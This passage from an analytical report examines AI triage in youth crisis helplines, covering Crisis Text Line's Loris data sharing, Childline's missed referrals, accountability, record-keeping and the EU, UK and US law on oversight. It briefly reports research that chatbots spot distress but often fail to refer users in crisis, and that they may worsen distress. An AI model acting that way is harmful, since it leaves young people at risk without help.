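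Larger surveys are less favourable. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes an Australian survey, published in 2022, of the general public and users of the crisis service Lifeline. Respondents overwhelmingly preferred a real person to an automated system, and about half expected that knowing about the automation would make them less willing to contact the service. Attitudes may have changed since, because chatbots are now far more common. Campbell told McBeth that people who use Whakarongorau's text and web services are "ready and comfortable" with AI support, provided they reach a person afterwards.

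Both could be right, because a service mostly hears from the people who stayed. Neville also discusses research which found that disclosing AI use can reduce trust, though people who discover it later may trust the service even less. This is a reason for a crisis line to disclose the AI at once and offer an easy way past it, as Welcome does.

### Services that keep AI out of the conversation

Some helplines have decided against AI in direct support. Lee Flinn, director of the Idaho Crisis and Suicide Hotline, part of the 988 network, told Boise State Public Radio's *Teenagers relying on AI chatbots for mental health care, emotional support* that young people who reach out always get a real person. The hotline does not use AI to support anyone directly by phone, text or chat. Trans Lifeline, a helpline for transgender people, promises that its support is human-led and not shaped by machine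 learning, according to Neville. Crisis Text Line uses AI in triage and training but has human counsellors in every conversation.

These promises are hard to keep if volunteers use AI on their own. Crisis Text Line volunteers told Neville that they used ChatGPT to proofread messages or look for ways to respond, and one pasted parts of real conversations into it. Neither the texter nor a supervisor watching the live conversation could tell that a volunteer had used a chatbot, because both would see only the finished message.

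### Young people who arrive from a general chatbot

Many young people now talk to an AI system before they contact any service. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those users, 63% had told nobody. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that 34% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for mental health support, and that recent users were no more likely than others to have turned to a professional.

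A chatbot can act as a gatekeeper by asking someone about suicide and directing them to help. In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research finding that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. RAND researcher Ryan McBain said in the NZ Herald's *Why AI chatbots may not be ready to support NZ teens* that a chatbot typically tells a suicidal user that they can contact a professional, while a counsellor might stay with them until someone else takes over. He suggested that companies have staff review the most worrying conversations within 24 or 72 hours, but even 24 hours could be too late for someone at imminent risk.

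In October 2026 the Irish text service Spunout reported that more young people were arriving from AI chatbots and that they were more distressed (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). They take longer to calm, and Spunout calls the emergency services when it can't calm them. This is one service's account. One possible explanation is that chatbots refer people only once they are very distressed, and another is that the conversation with the chatbot made them worse.

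People move between 1737 and chatbots in both directions. One woman told Consumer NZ that she tried ChatGPT after 1737 was too busy to take her call. Ask Groov, a wellbeing chatbot for adults that Health New Zealand endorses, directs people to 1737 when they need more support, according to FutureFive's *Groov AI health coach lifts user confidence by 32%* (2026). Anyone who texts 1737 on that advice may now get a reply from a second AI system before one from a counsellor.

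Referrals from chatbots could be difficult for software to rank. A boy who has spent an hour telling a chatbot about his plans may open with "an AI told me to text you", which contains no sign of risk. A service could ask people how they found it, then compare the software's flags for those referred by a chatbot with counsellors' ratings.

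## Who is answerable inside the service when a contact goes wrong?

Suppose the 15-year-old who texts at one in the morning is at imminent risk, the software does not flag her, and she leaves the queue after 40 minutes. Several people in the service could each truthfully point to someone else. The volunteers never saw her message, and the supervisor was watching a dozen other conversations. The clinical lead had approved a threshold that was bound to miss some people, and the trustees had agreed to use software trained by a supplier abroad.

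Being answerable means having to explain a decision and help put right what went wrong. It is broader than legal liability, which depends on statute and the courts. People can fairly be asked to explain only what they control, and control in a crisis service is spread widely.

### From counsellor to regulator

| Who | What they control | What they can be asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | The questions in the conversation, the risk rating and the call for a supervisor | Whether they asked about suicide, and what they did with the answer |
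| Supervisor | Help during conversations, overrides where the service allows them, and often escalation | Why a waiting contact stayed where it was, and when they called for help |
| Clinical lead | The definition of high risk, the threshold and the rules for breaking confidentiality | How many missed contacts they expected, and why they accepted that number |
| Chief executive | Staffing, budget, choice of software and quality checks | Why too few people were on shift, and how soon the service found the error |
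| Trustees | Overall direction, and how the service uses conversation data | What evidence they had that triage and escalation worked |
| Software supplier | Training data, training label and updates | Error rates for each group of users, and what changed in each version |
| Funder | The amount of money, its conditions and when it ends | Why a service lost money or had to turn people away |
| Regulator | Investigations and published findings | What it checked before accepting the service's account |

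Crisis Text Line builds its own software, so it is both the service and the supplier. Kids Help Phone, which has relied on Crisis Text Line's algorithm, would need its supplier's help to explain a wrong ranking.

It is often hard to tell who chose the threshold. In the invented service, the middle threshold misses seven people a day. Whoever chose it could have predicted roughly how many people it would miss, though not which ones. Cerebral, the telehealth company, spread the decision across a group. A crisis line could also decide as a group and still have one named person approve the threshold.

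Funders are the furthest from the conversation, but they affect how long every young person waits because they decide how many counsellors a service can afford. When the US government closed the 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth, no counsellor or software supplier could have kept sending those contacts to specialists.

### Childline's 37 high-risk contacts

Childline promises children confidentiality, but its staff must break that promise when a child is at serious or immediate risk. In June 2026 it became public that they had not done so properly in 37 high-risk contacts. These included reports of physical and sexual abuse, neglect and suicidal thoughts (Winson, *NSPCC admits failing to pass on details relating to children*).

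The accounts differ on what went wrong. Winson reports that staff did not pass the contacts on quickly enough, while Eichler (2026), in *NSPCC admits failing to report high-risk child contacts to councils*, reports that over six months they did not pass them on to police or local authorities at all. None of the public accounts attributes the failure to AI, but the case still shows how a service can find and report its own errors.

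#### How the errors came to light

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, told Winson that routine inspections had first identified one young person whose disclosures staff should have reported to the police immediately. It did not say who carried them out. The NSPCC then audited high-risk contacts to Childline, changed its management and governance as a result, and described all this in a serious incident report to the Commission.

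The charity is understood to have sent that report in October 2025, according to Civil Society's *Regulator in contact with NSPCC over Childline referrals error* (2026). The public learned of it about eight months later, when the Guardian reported it on 23 June 2026. Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, said the charity was "truly sorry". The published accounts don't make clear whether the NSPCC had contacted any of the 37 young people, some of whom it may have been unable to trace.

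The number 37 is hard to interpret without knowing how many contacts staff should have passed on. Childline delivered 162,018 counselling sessions in the year to March 2025, so 37 in six months would be about one session in 2,200. But most sessions need no referral. If 200 contacts needed one, staff failed to refer nearly one in five, and if 2,000 did, they failed to refer fewer than one in 50. The NSPCC does not appear to have published how many contacts needed a referral.

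The audit was also limited to contacts that staff had already categorised as high-risk. If a volunteer had misjudged a girl's danger and recorded her contact as ordinary, the audit would have missed her. Finding such cases would mean re-reading a sample of the other contacts, just as it would for cases missed by software.

#### Who could have known

A manager on shift advises Childline volunteers. A director of services runs Childline, reports to the chief executive and works with a chief social worker, who is also responsible for safeguarding across the organisation, according to NSPCC's *Candidate Briefing Pack* (2026). A trustee committee oversees the quality of services, and one trustee leads on safeguarding. The pack describes the structure in May 2026, after the governance changes, so it may have been different when the errors happened.

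The published accounts don't identify which step failed. A volunteer may not have told the manager, the manager may have decided against a referral, or the two may have agreed on a referral that nobody sent. Better training would help with the first, closer supervision with the second, and a system that tracks unfinished referrals with the third.

People above the manager depend on what is reported to them. The NSPCC's unpaid trustees have overall control of the charity. Childline also files its own accounts, and its *Report of the Trustees* (2025) describes its main risk as the NSPCC falling short of stakeholders' expectations. That wording could cover almost any failure, so a trustee could not use it to find out whether staff were making urgent referrals on time.

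NSPCC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* attributes a 14% fall in counselling sessions to changes to the service, recruitment difficulties and technical problems. The number of sessions measures how busy Childline was. To check on safety, trustees would need measures such as the time from a child's disclosure to the call to the police, and the number of those calls made late.

Under updated Charity Commission guidance, trustees should look for evidence that safeguarding works in practice and not rely only on statistics and management reports, according to Mondaq's *Safeguarding*. The suggested methods include reviewing past concerns, listening to staff and beneficiaries, and commissioning outside reviews.

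Some of the people responsible have also changed. Sherwood became chief executive in January 2025, and the board has had a new chair since December 2025. Applications for director of services closed on 1 June 2026, three weeks before the errors became public. A new director can be held to the improvement plan, but can't explain a decision made on a night shift the year before unless someone recorded it.

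#### The £7 million plan and the regulator

The NSPCC's renewal plan includes £7 million for new technology, along with new training for staff, volunteers and managers, stronger governance and more quality checks. That is about 6% of the roughly £120 million the charity raises each year. The charity gives no details of the technology in these accounts, so it is unclear whether the technology includes AI or any ranking of the queue.

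Ranking the queue would not have helped the 37 children, because they had all already reached Childline and staff had recognised the risk. A simpler tool might have helped, such as one that alerts a manager when nobody has recorded a referral within an hour of a high-risk rating.

The Charity Commission said it would monitor the improvements and was assured that the trustees were taking the matter seriously. It does not appear to have published any findings since. The statement is stronger evidence that the charity responded than that its changes have worked.

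In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found the regulator, the Commission, in contempt of Parliament for trying to stop two ombudsman reports from reaching the House of Commons, according to Civil Society's *Whistleblowers urge minister to retract ‘premature’ backing of commission leaders*. The reports criticised the Commission's handling of recommendations about sexual abuse inquiries at two charities. Its chair apologised unreservedly. The case has no reported link to Childline, but it is a reason for the Commission to publish what it checks.

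### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In January 2022, Crisis Text Line faced a scandal over how it used texters' messages. The scandal did not involve a mishandled contact, but the service trains its ranking software on the same conversations, and the same board is answerable for both uses.

The fullest account is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* by boyd (2022), a founding board member. The board wanted income that did not depend on donors. It refused to sell data outright, and it objected to billing insurers, partly because insurers wanted the data. Large technology companies were sending people in crisis to the service, often without paying anything towards the cost.

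Crisis Text Line's board let its founder, Nancy Lublin, start a company, Loris.ai, to train other organisations' staff using lessons from the service. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share and the right to a seat on the company's board. By the time of the data-sharing scandal, Loris was selling AI software to help customer service staff respond to a customer's tone, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

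Crisis Text Line gave Loris conversation data after removing identifying details. The service said, in a description quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, that Loris had to request the data and did not have open access to it. The service disclosed the relationship on its blog in March 2018. It has not said in these accounts how many conversations it shared.

#### Three days to end it

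Politico reported the arrangement on Friday 28 January 2022, and on Monday 31 January Crisis Text Line ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. The objections in between came from several directions:

- **A privacy group.** EPIC (2022), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the commercial use of crisis messages an ethical violation, however well the service had removed personal details.
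- **A federal official.** Carr (2022), a commissioner at the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to both chief executives asking them to stop at once.
- **A US senator**, according to INTO, an online magazine quoting Politico.

Crisis Text Line first defended itself by quoting EPIC's earlier praise of it as "a model steward of personal data". According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022), EPIC replied that the praise came from a 2018 letter about sharing data with academic researchers, and that it had discussed the service's methods but not done a technical review of them. A board that relies on an outside endorsement needs to know what the endorser checked.

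A vice-president told the BBC that Loris had accessed no data since the beginning of 2020, well before the scandal. The board later froze the agreement and committed to reconsidering it in 2022 under a new chief executive. It had chosen to deal first with serious concerns that employees had raised in June 2020, a choice that boyd, who chaired the board for part of that time, defends as putting staff and texters first. The agreement then ended within three days of a news report.

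#### What texters had agreed to

Texters received a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure, according to *The Crisis Text Line responds to scrutiny over sharing data* in The Waltonian, a student newspaper. Critics doubted that people in crisis would have understood it. Silicon Republic reported that researchers have traced supposedly anonymous records back to individuals, though no public report appears to show this happening with the Loris data.

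WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would have kept texting if the service had told them plainly that their conversation would help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer service tool. This was the main complaint, and removing names from the data would not have answered it.

On this point boyd largely agreed with the critics. She wrote that terms of service are not consent and that she had always assumed nobody in crisis would read them. But she also thinks it is right to use old conversations without explicit consent for some purposes, including training counsellors and improving the triage algorithm. In her view, answering people in order of arrival may look fair but fails those who need help fastest.

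Triage has a better case for using past conversations than Loris did, because it benefits other people in crisis. A teenager would probably keep texting if the service told her it used past conversations to work out who needed help first, although nobody appears to have tested this. A service could include that explanation in its automatic greeting.

Crisis Text Line's earlier arrangement for sharing data with researchers had more safeguards than its agreement with Loris. Before giving researchers access, it spent a year deciding how to select them and set up an ethics committee with help from the University of Michigan and two federal health agencies, according to Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say*. Texters could also opt out. By boyd's account, the Loris agreement copied the limits on researchers' access, but Loris, unlike the researchers, was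 part-owned by the charity. Some board members saw the company as a way to reduce financial risk, which gave them a reason to approve the request they were judging.

The case also shows how much a board can know about triage. In boyd's account, ranking the queue was an ethical decision she struggled with for years, and the board knew that signals in opening messages could be biased. The board commissioned two outside audits, one of data governance and one of ethical use and bias, but she does not give their findings. Crisis Text Line's trustees can therefore be asked what they learned about whom the algorithm misjudges.

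A service that licenses the software has less direct access to answers about it. The BBC reported that a similar UK helpline, which used Crisis Text Line's software, had been assured that its data had not gone to Loris. A service can rely more on such an assurance if its contract lets it check.

### Do volunteers take the blame for the machine?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

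One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Operator error still became a large part of the public explanation.

Volunteers who work from a ranked queue lack control in the way Elish describes. In 2016, volunteers at Crisis Text Line could not see the queue, so it would have been unfair to ask one of them why a girl lower down in it had waited 40 minutes.

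It is less clear that volunteers take the blame. No service appears to have publicly blamed a volunteer for a ranking error, but it could happen unintentionally. If the software ranks a texter too low and the conversation fails because they are angry about the long wait, the record names the volunteer, while the service may have no record of the software's error. Unless Shout's automatic monitoring of volunteers accounts for the wait, those on the busiest shifts will look worse than they are.

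Supervisors may be more exposed to blame. A service can describe them as the human check on the software because they can probably change the order of the queue, but they have little time to do so. If a missed contact ends badly, the explanation may stop at the supervisor, who could have stepped in, and leave out whoever decided how many conversations one supervisor should watch.

#### Why frontline judgement still has to count

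Critics can reply that this argument excuses too much. Only the counsellor can ask a girl whether she has a plan for tonight, and the software's ranking, right or wrong, doesn't stop the counsellor from asking. If counsellors could always blame the software, they would have less reason to ask. Children also confide in a person rather than an organisation, and they are entitled to expect that person to act on what they say. In the Childline case, the reported failures were in what people did after a child had spoken.

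The reply is right about the conversation but mostly doesn't apply to the queue. A volunteer should answer for what she asked and whom she told, the clinical lead for the threshold, and the chief executive for the number of people on shift.

It is harder to decide who is answerable when the software affects the conversation. Suppose a volunteer sees that a contact has no flag, relaxes and doesn't ask about suicide. She has broken a rule she knew. But the service chose to show her whether the contact was flagged, and the evidence on automation bias gave it reason to expect that the lack of a flag would reassure some volunteers. Both decisions need explaining, and retraining the volunteer would address only hers.

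Asking staff to explain a decision is also different from punishing them for it. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to leave an override unrecorded or to rate a conversation as lower-risk than it was, and the service then loses the information it needs to find the next error.

### Records that make an error traceable

An investigator who wants to know why a girl waited 22 minutes needs more than the transcript. No crisis service appears to have published a full list of what it keeps, but a useful record of each contact would include:

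| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The messages the software had read | Whether there was any sign of danger at that point |
| Score, threshold and flag | Whether the software missed her narrowly or by a long way |
| Model version | Whether an update caused the error, and which model to run again on the same messages |
| Times of arrival, answer and departure | How long she waited, and whether she left |
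| Override | Who moved the contact, in which direction and why |
| Outcome | The counsellor's rating, the time of any escalation and what happened next |

Together these can separate causes that look the same from outside. For the girl who waited 22 minutes, with scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.40, the record might contain any of the following:

- **A score of 0.05.** Her opening messages gave the software little to go on, so the service should look at what it asks people before ranking them.
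- **A score of 0.38.** She fell just short, and the clinical lead should explain the threshold.
- **No score.** The software failed to process her contact. The supplier should explain the fault, and the service should explain why nobody noticed.
- **A flag and an override.** A member of staff moved her down and should have recorded a reason.
- **A flag and no override.** The software was right and she still waited, most likely because too few counsellors were on shift. That is a question for the chief executive and the funder.

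The service also has to keep each old version of the model or be able to get it back from the supplier. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the software would still give the same score to the same messages. The service must also record who changed the threshold and when, because a girl who texted the day before a change waited under a different rule.

Privacy limits the records a service can keep. Crisis Text Line lets texters delete their data by sending a codeword, an option that boyd supports and that matters more since the controversy over sharing data with Loris. If a girl uses it, the service loses the messages needed to judge whether the software should have recognised that she was in danger. It could still keep the score, the model version and the times if its privacy notice discloses this. An investigator could then find out how long she waited, but not whether the score was reasonable.

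Outcomes are the hardest thing to record. Emergency responders do not necessarily tell Crisis Text Line whether a texter survived the night, boyd wrote. Barry Larker of Childline told the New Statesman that stretched police forces are one reason the service is slow to hear back about cases it raises. A service can at least record when it asked about an outcome and whether anyone replied.

The service can also record its own part in full. For each of the 37 Childline contacts, recording when the child disclosed the danger and when someone told the authorities would be enough to show whether staff passed it on late or never.

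## What does the law require of human oversight?

No country appears to have passed a law specifically on software that ranks a helpline's queue. The rules that may apply come from general laws on AI, personal data, medical devices and negligence, and from conditions that governments attach to funding. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but its main duties for this kind of software do not start until December 2027.

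### Does the AI Act cover a crisis text line?

The Act places heavy duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those for uses listed in its Annex III. Point 5(d), reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", systems that dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters and medical aid, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It doesn't mention helplines.

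The best argument that the EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI triage in youth crisis services comes from two examples that the European Commission classes as high-risk in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). One is a mental health crisis triage chatbot that assesses the urgency of chats with emergency mental health services, without making a clinical assessment. The other is software that identifies life-threatening calls before anyone picks up and alerts the call-taker. In the second example a person still decides which call to answer first, so a service could not avoid the Act's duties by giving a supervisor the final say.

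The argument against starts with the word "emergency". The Commission suggests interpreting "emergency calls" with the help of EU telecoms law. Under that law, an emergency communication can be a text message, but it must go to a public safety answering point, such as a 112 centre, run by a public authority or a private organisation recognised by the state. Young people who text a helpline usually want someone to talk to, not an ambulance, and many are not in immediate danger.

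The answer therefore depends on whether a helpline is an "emergency mental health service", a term the draft does not define. A children's helpline that answers in order of arrival has no ranking software to classify. The argument that the Act applies seems stronger for a line that uses software to find suicidal texters and move them to the front, because the chatbot in the Commission's example does much the same.

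The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. National regulators are still likely to follow the guidelines. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

Some software that crisis lines use would fall outside point 5(d). The Commission excludes simulators that train responders, and tools that transcribe emergency calls and pick out keywords without classifying the call. Software that labels finished conversations probably falls outside too, because nobody is waiting for its result.

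The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A ranking model is unlikely to qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour. A suicide risk score probably counts as profiling.

The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A provider outside the EU has to comply if it supplies the EU market. Ireland's spunout shares a platform with Crisis Text Line, a US charity, so Crisis Text Line could be the provider and spunout the deployer. Shout is in the UK, so the Act does not apply to how it ranks its own queue.

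### What the Act requires of providers and deployers

#### Powers for the people who oversee the software

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the staff assigned to this work are able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
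- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

On a crisis line, this would mean at least one person on shift can see the queue and change its order. Crisis Text Line's counsellors could do neither in 2016, so the system would have complied only if supervisors could do both. Stopping the system safely would require a fallback, such as answering in order of arrival. Staff would also need to know the software's sensitivity, ideally for each group of users, to understand its limits.

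Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to override the software, but not that they do so. A supervisor handling 15 live conversations might never open an unflagged message. The service could then meet the wording of the override duty without correcting any of the contacts the software missed. However, the article also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety, and a regulator could argue that an override supervisors have no time to use does not achieve this.

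*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises how the Act divides responsibility, arguing that a focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. On a crisis line, the context includes how many conversations each supervisor watches, which the deployer controls.

Article 26 covers part of this gap. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also:

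- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

"Support" in the Act could include enough time to read the queue, although the Act sets no staffing ratio. Six months may be too short a time to keep logs, because the public learned of Childline's referral errors about eight months after the charity reported them to its regulator, and families may take longer than that to ask questions.

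#### Assessing the effect on people's rights

The EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Recital 96, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, gives healthcare and social services as examples of these services, so the duty would probably cover a charity that runs a crisis line.

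According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight measures, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to the national regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change.

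A youth line could not complete this honestly with only one overall accuracy figure. The duty might therefore lead services to ask suppliers for unpublished figures, such as error rates by age.

#### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

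Systems in service before the deadline fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

A charity could therefore run a ranking model indefinitely without being subject to these duties. Crisis Text Line retrains its model on counsellors' ratings, and it is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a significant change in design. Replacing a word list with a neural network would almost certainly count.

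One duty already in force, since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An EU helpline that introduced AI intake like New Zealand's Welcome would need to tell young people at the start that they are interacting with AI. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that such labels do not show people who is accountable for the content or what to do if it is wrong.

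### Is a place in the queue an automated decision?

Data protection law already applies to ranking software in Europe. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Whether this right applies to a crisis line's triage depends on how much staff contribute to the ranking and how much the ranking affects the person seeking help.

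#### How much human involvement is enough

EU data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A ranking that takes effect before anyone looks at it is solely automated, even if a supervisor who never reads the queue could change the order.

The Court of Justice extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a woman's ability to repay debts, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

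If a helpline buys its risk scores from a supplier and staff nearly always accept them, the same reasoning could make the supplier responsible for an automated decision. It is unclear how often staff would have to disagree with the scores before they no longer counted as drawing strongly on them. The Swedish dispatchers, for example, followed their software in about four out of five cases.

#### Whether the effect is significant

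A service could argue that the effect of its ranking is too small to count. The software doesn't refuse anyone, and everyone who stays eventually reaches a counsellor. In the queue example, a missed contact waits only 2.4 minutes longer than it would if contacts were answered in order of arrival.

But Article 22 concerns the effect on the individual. The same girl waits about 17 minutes longer than she would if the software had flagged her, and more than two hours longer in the busy version of the example. Most people who had to wait at Open Up left before a counsellor answered. The 2018 guidelines also list decisions that affect access to health services among those that may be significant.

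No court appears to have ruled on whether a person's place in a helpline queue affects them significantly. The effect would usually be trivial on a quiet afternoon, but it is hard to see how the law could treat it as insignificant for a teenager at imminent risk on a busy night. A service can't know in advance which contacts will be significantly affected, so the safer course is to treat every ranking as a significant decision.

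#### What follows if Article 22 applies

Messages about suicidal thoughts are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. A service may use them to make a significant decision solely by automated means only if the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. The service must also provide safeguards, normally including a way to reach a human and contest the decision.

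Consent is a poor fit for a child in crisis. An automatic greeting could ask for it, but some children would agree without reading and others would give up. Consent also has to be free, and a child who believes that refusing will mean a longer wait has little choice. Contesting the decision also makes little sense, because the child would have reached a counsellor or left by the time anyone considered the objection.

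The better solution is for a trained member of staff to read each message soon after the software scores it, with the power to change the contact's place in the ranking. The decision would then no longer be solely automated, and staff would also find some of the missed contacts.

Recital 71 of the GDPR goes further, stating that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals are not binding like articles, and the 2018 guidelines accept exceptions where necessary, such as to protect a child's welfare. Answering a suicidal child first is a good example of such protection.

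Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, a child should not need a parent's consent for preventive or counselling services offered directly to children. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 also lets confidential counselling services use health data without consent in some circumstances, such as when asking for consent would harm the service.

#### The UK's 2025 changes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling led to the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

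The Act relaxed the limits on automated decisions that use ordinary personal data but kept strict limits for health data. If Shout's ranking is a significant decision, the change therefore does little to loosen the rules that apply to it. The charity hasn't publicly described anyone checking the order of its queue, so it is unclear whether human involvement there would count as meaningful.

### When triage software counts as a medical device

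Whether EU law treats triage software as a medical device depends largely on whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. A developer could reasonably argue that software presented as a way to decide which message a counsellor reads first is not a medical device. Software presented as predicting suicide attempts, so that clinicians can treat people, is much more likely to be one.

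A service can't avoid the rules by describing its model modestly, because regulators also look at instructions and advertising. A charity that tells donors its model detects suicide risk as well as a clinician could weaken its argument that the rules don't apply.

Under EU medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death. An independent body must assess it before it goes on the market. It can also be high-risk under the AI Act, with duties from 2 August 2028. The European Commission says that emergency healthcare triage systems that are not medical devices still fall under point 5(d), so they would still be subject to the oversight duties.

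In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or other conditions. A 2016 law excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. A queue ranking that gives no reasons to an unlicensed volunteer would not meet that test. The FDA could still lack authority over it if ordering a queue is not a medical purpose. No regulator appears to have publicly classified a crisis line's ranking software as a medical device.

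### United States: funding conditions and state laws

The clearest federal conditions on AI in crisis services come from a funding notice. SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator* offered up to $231 million a year to an organisation to run the 988 network, with an expected start date of 15 May 2026. It states that "All artificial intelligence use must be approved by SAMHSA", but sets no test for approval and does not mention overrides. It also encourages the administrator to promote using AI to review the quality of conversations.

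The notice also requires a priority queue for people who report suicidal thoughts in the survey before a chat or text. GAO did not describe such a queue in its account of 988's routing, so the queue may be new or GAO may have left it out. A rule based on one survey answer does not need AI, and staff can explain it easily. But some people may exaggerate to be answered sooner, as happened at Open Up.

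Other conditions would make errors easier to trace:

- **Deaths and serious injuries.** The administrator must have a procedure for reviewing suicides and attempts by people who had contact with 988, including the causes and, where the law allows, autopsy records.
- **Definition of imminent risk.** SAMHSA must approve the definition and any change to it.
- **Control of systems.** The administrator must be able to hand over anything built or run with federal money to SAMHSA without licensing restrictions, which could help an investigator obtain an old version of a model.

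The review of deaths is the most important of these conditions because crisis lines rarely learn what happened to the people who contacted them. It is unclear whether someone who left the queue would count as having had contact. The conditions bind the network's administrator and apply to the 200 or more local centres only through their agreements with it. They do not apply to crisis lines outside the network.

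State laws on AI in therapy focus on conversations. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The last restriction could apply to triage, since software that scores suicide risk arguably detects a mental state.

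The ban applies to licensed professionals, however, so a crisis line staffed by clinical social workers might break it by using software that a line staffed by volunteers could use. A service could argue that sorting a queue is administrative and that crisis support is not therapy. AI intake carries more legal risk, because the Act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health, so a breathing exercise might count.

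Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots excludes AI that only analyses what a person writes in order to connect them with a human therapist. This exclusion probably covers ranking software, though it refers to therapists and many crisis line counsellors are volunteers.

### Canada and New Zealand

Kids Help Phone takes contacts from Quebec, which has had a rule on automated decisions since September 2023. An organisation that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing must tell them so. If they ask, it must also explain the main reasons, and it must let them put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Quebec's rule doesn't require the decision to have a significant effect, so a place in a queue could count even when the wait is short. A proposed Canadian federal law on AI lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary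 session.

Health New Zealand's AI governance group does not appear to have published a decision on Whakarongorau's planned navigation tool. The minister predicted to RNZ that the project "will be approved". He also advised people to enter only information they felt comfortable sharing. The tool is separate from Welcome, so approval of one would not cover the other.

General health law still applies in New Zealand. The code of patients' rights entitles people to care of an appropriate standard, and they can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner. The country's health privacy rules require providers to take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate before using it. An AI summary that left out a suicide plan could raise questions under both, though neither mentions AI or gives staff a right to override it.

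### Who is legally liable when a contact goes wrong?

To win a negligence claim, a family would generally have to show that the service owed the young person a duty of care, that it acted unreasonably and that this caused the harm. Two English cases suggest how a court might approach a queue, although neither involved a helpline or AI.

In Kent v Griffiths (2000), an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack. The court found the ambulance service liable because it had accepted the call and had no good reason for the delay. The judges noted that the case did not involve a shortage of ambulances or a choice between patients. A crisis line does choose which contacts to answer first, so a long wait alone would probably not make it liable. A family would have a stronger case if the service had ignored a known fault, or had left contacts at the back of the queue when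 the software failed to score them.

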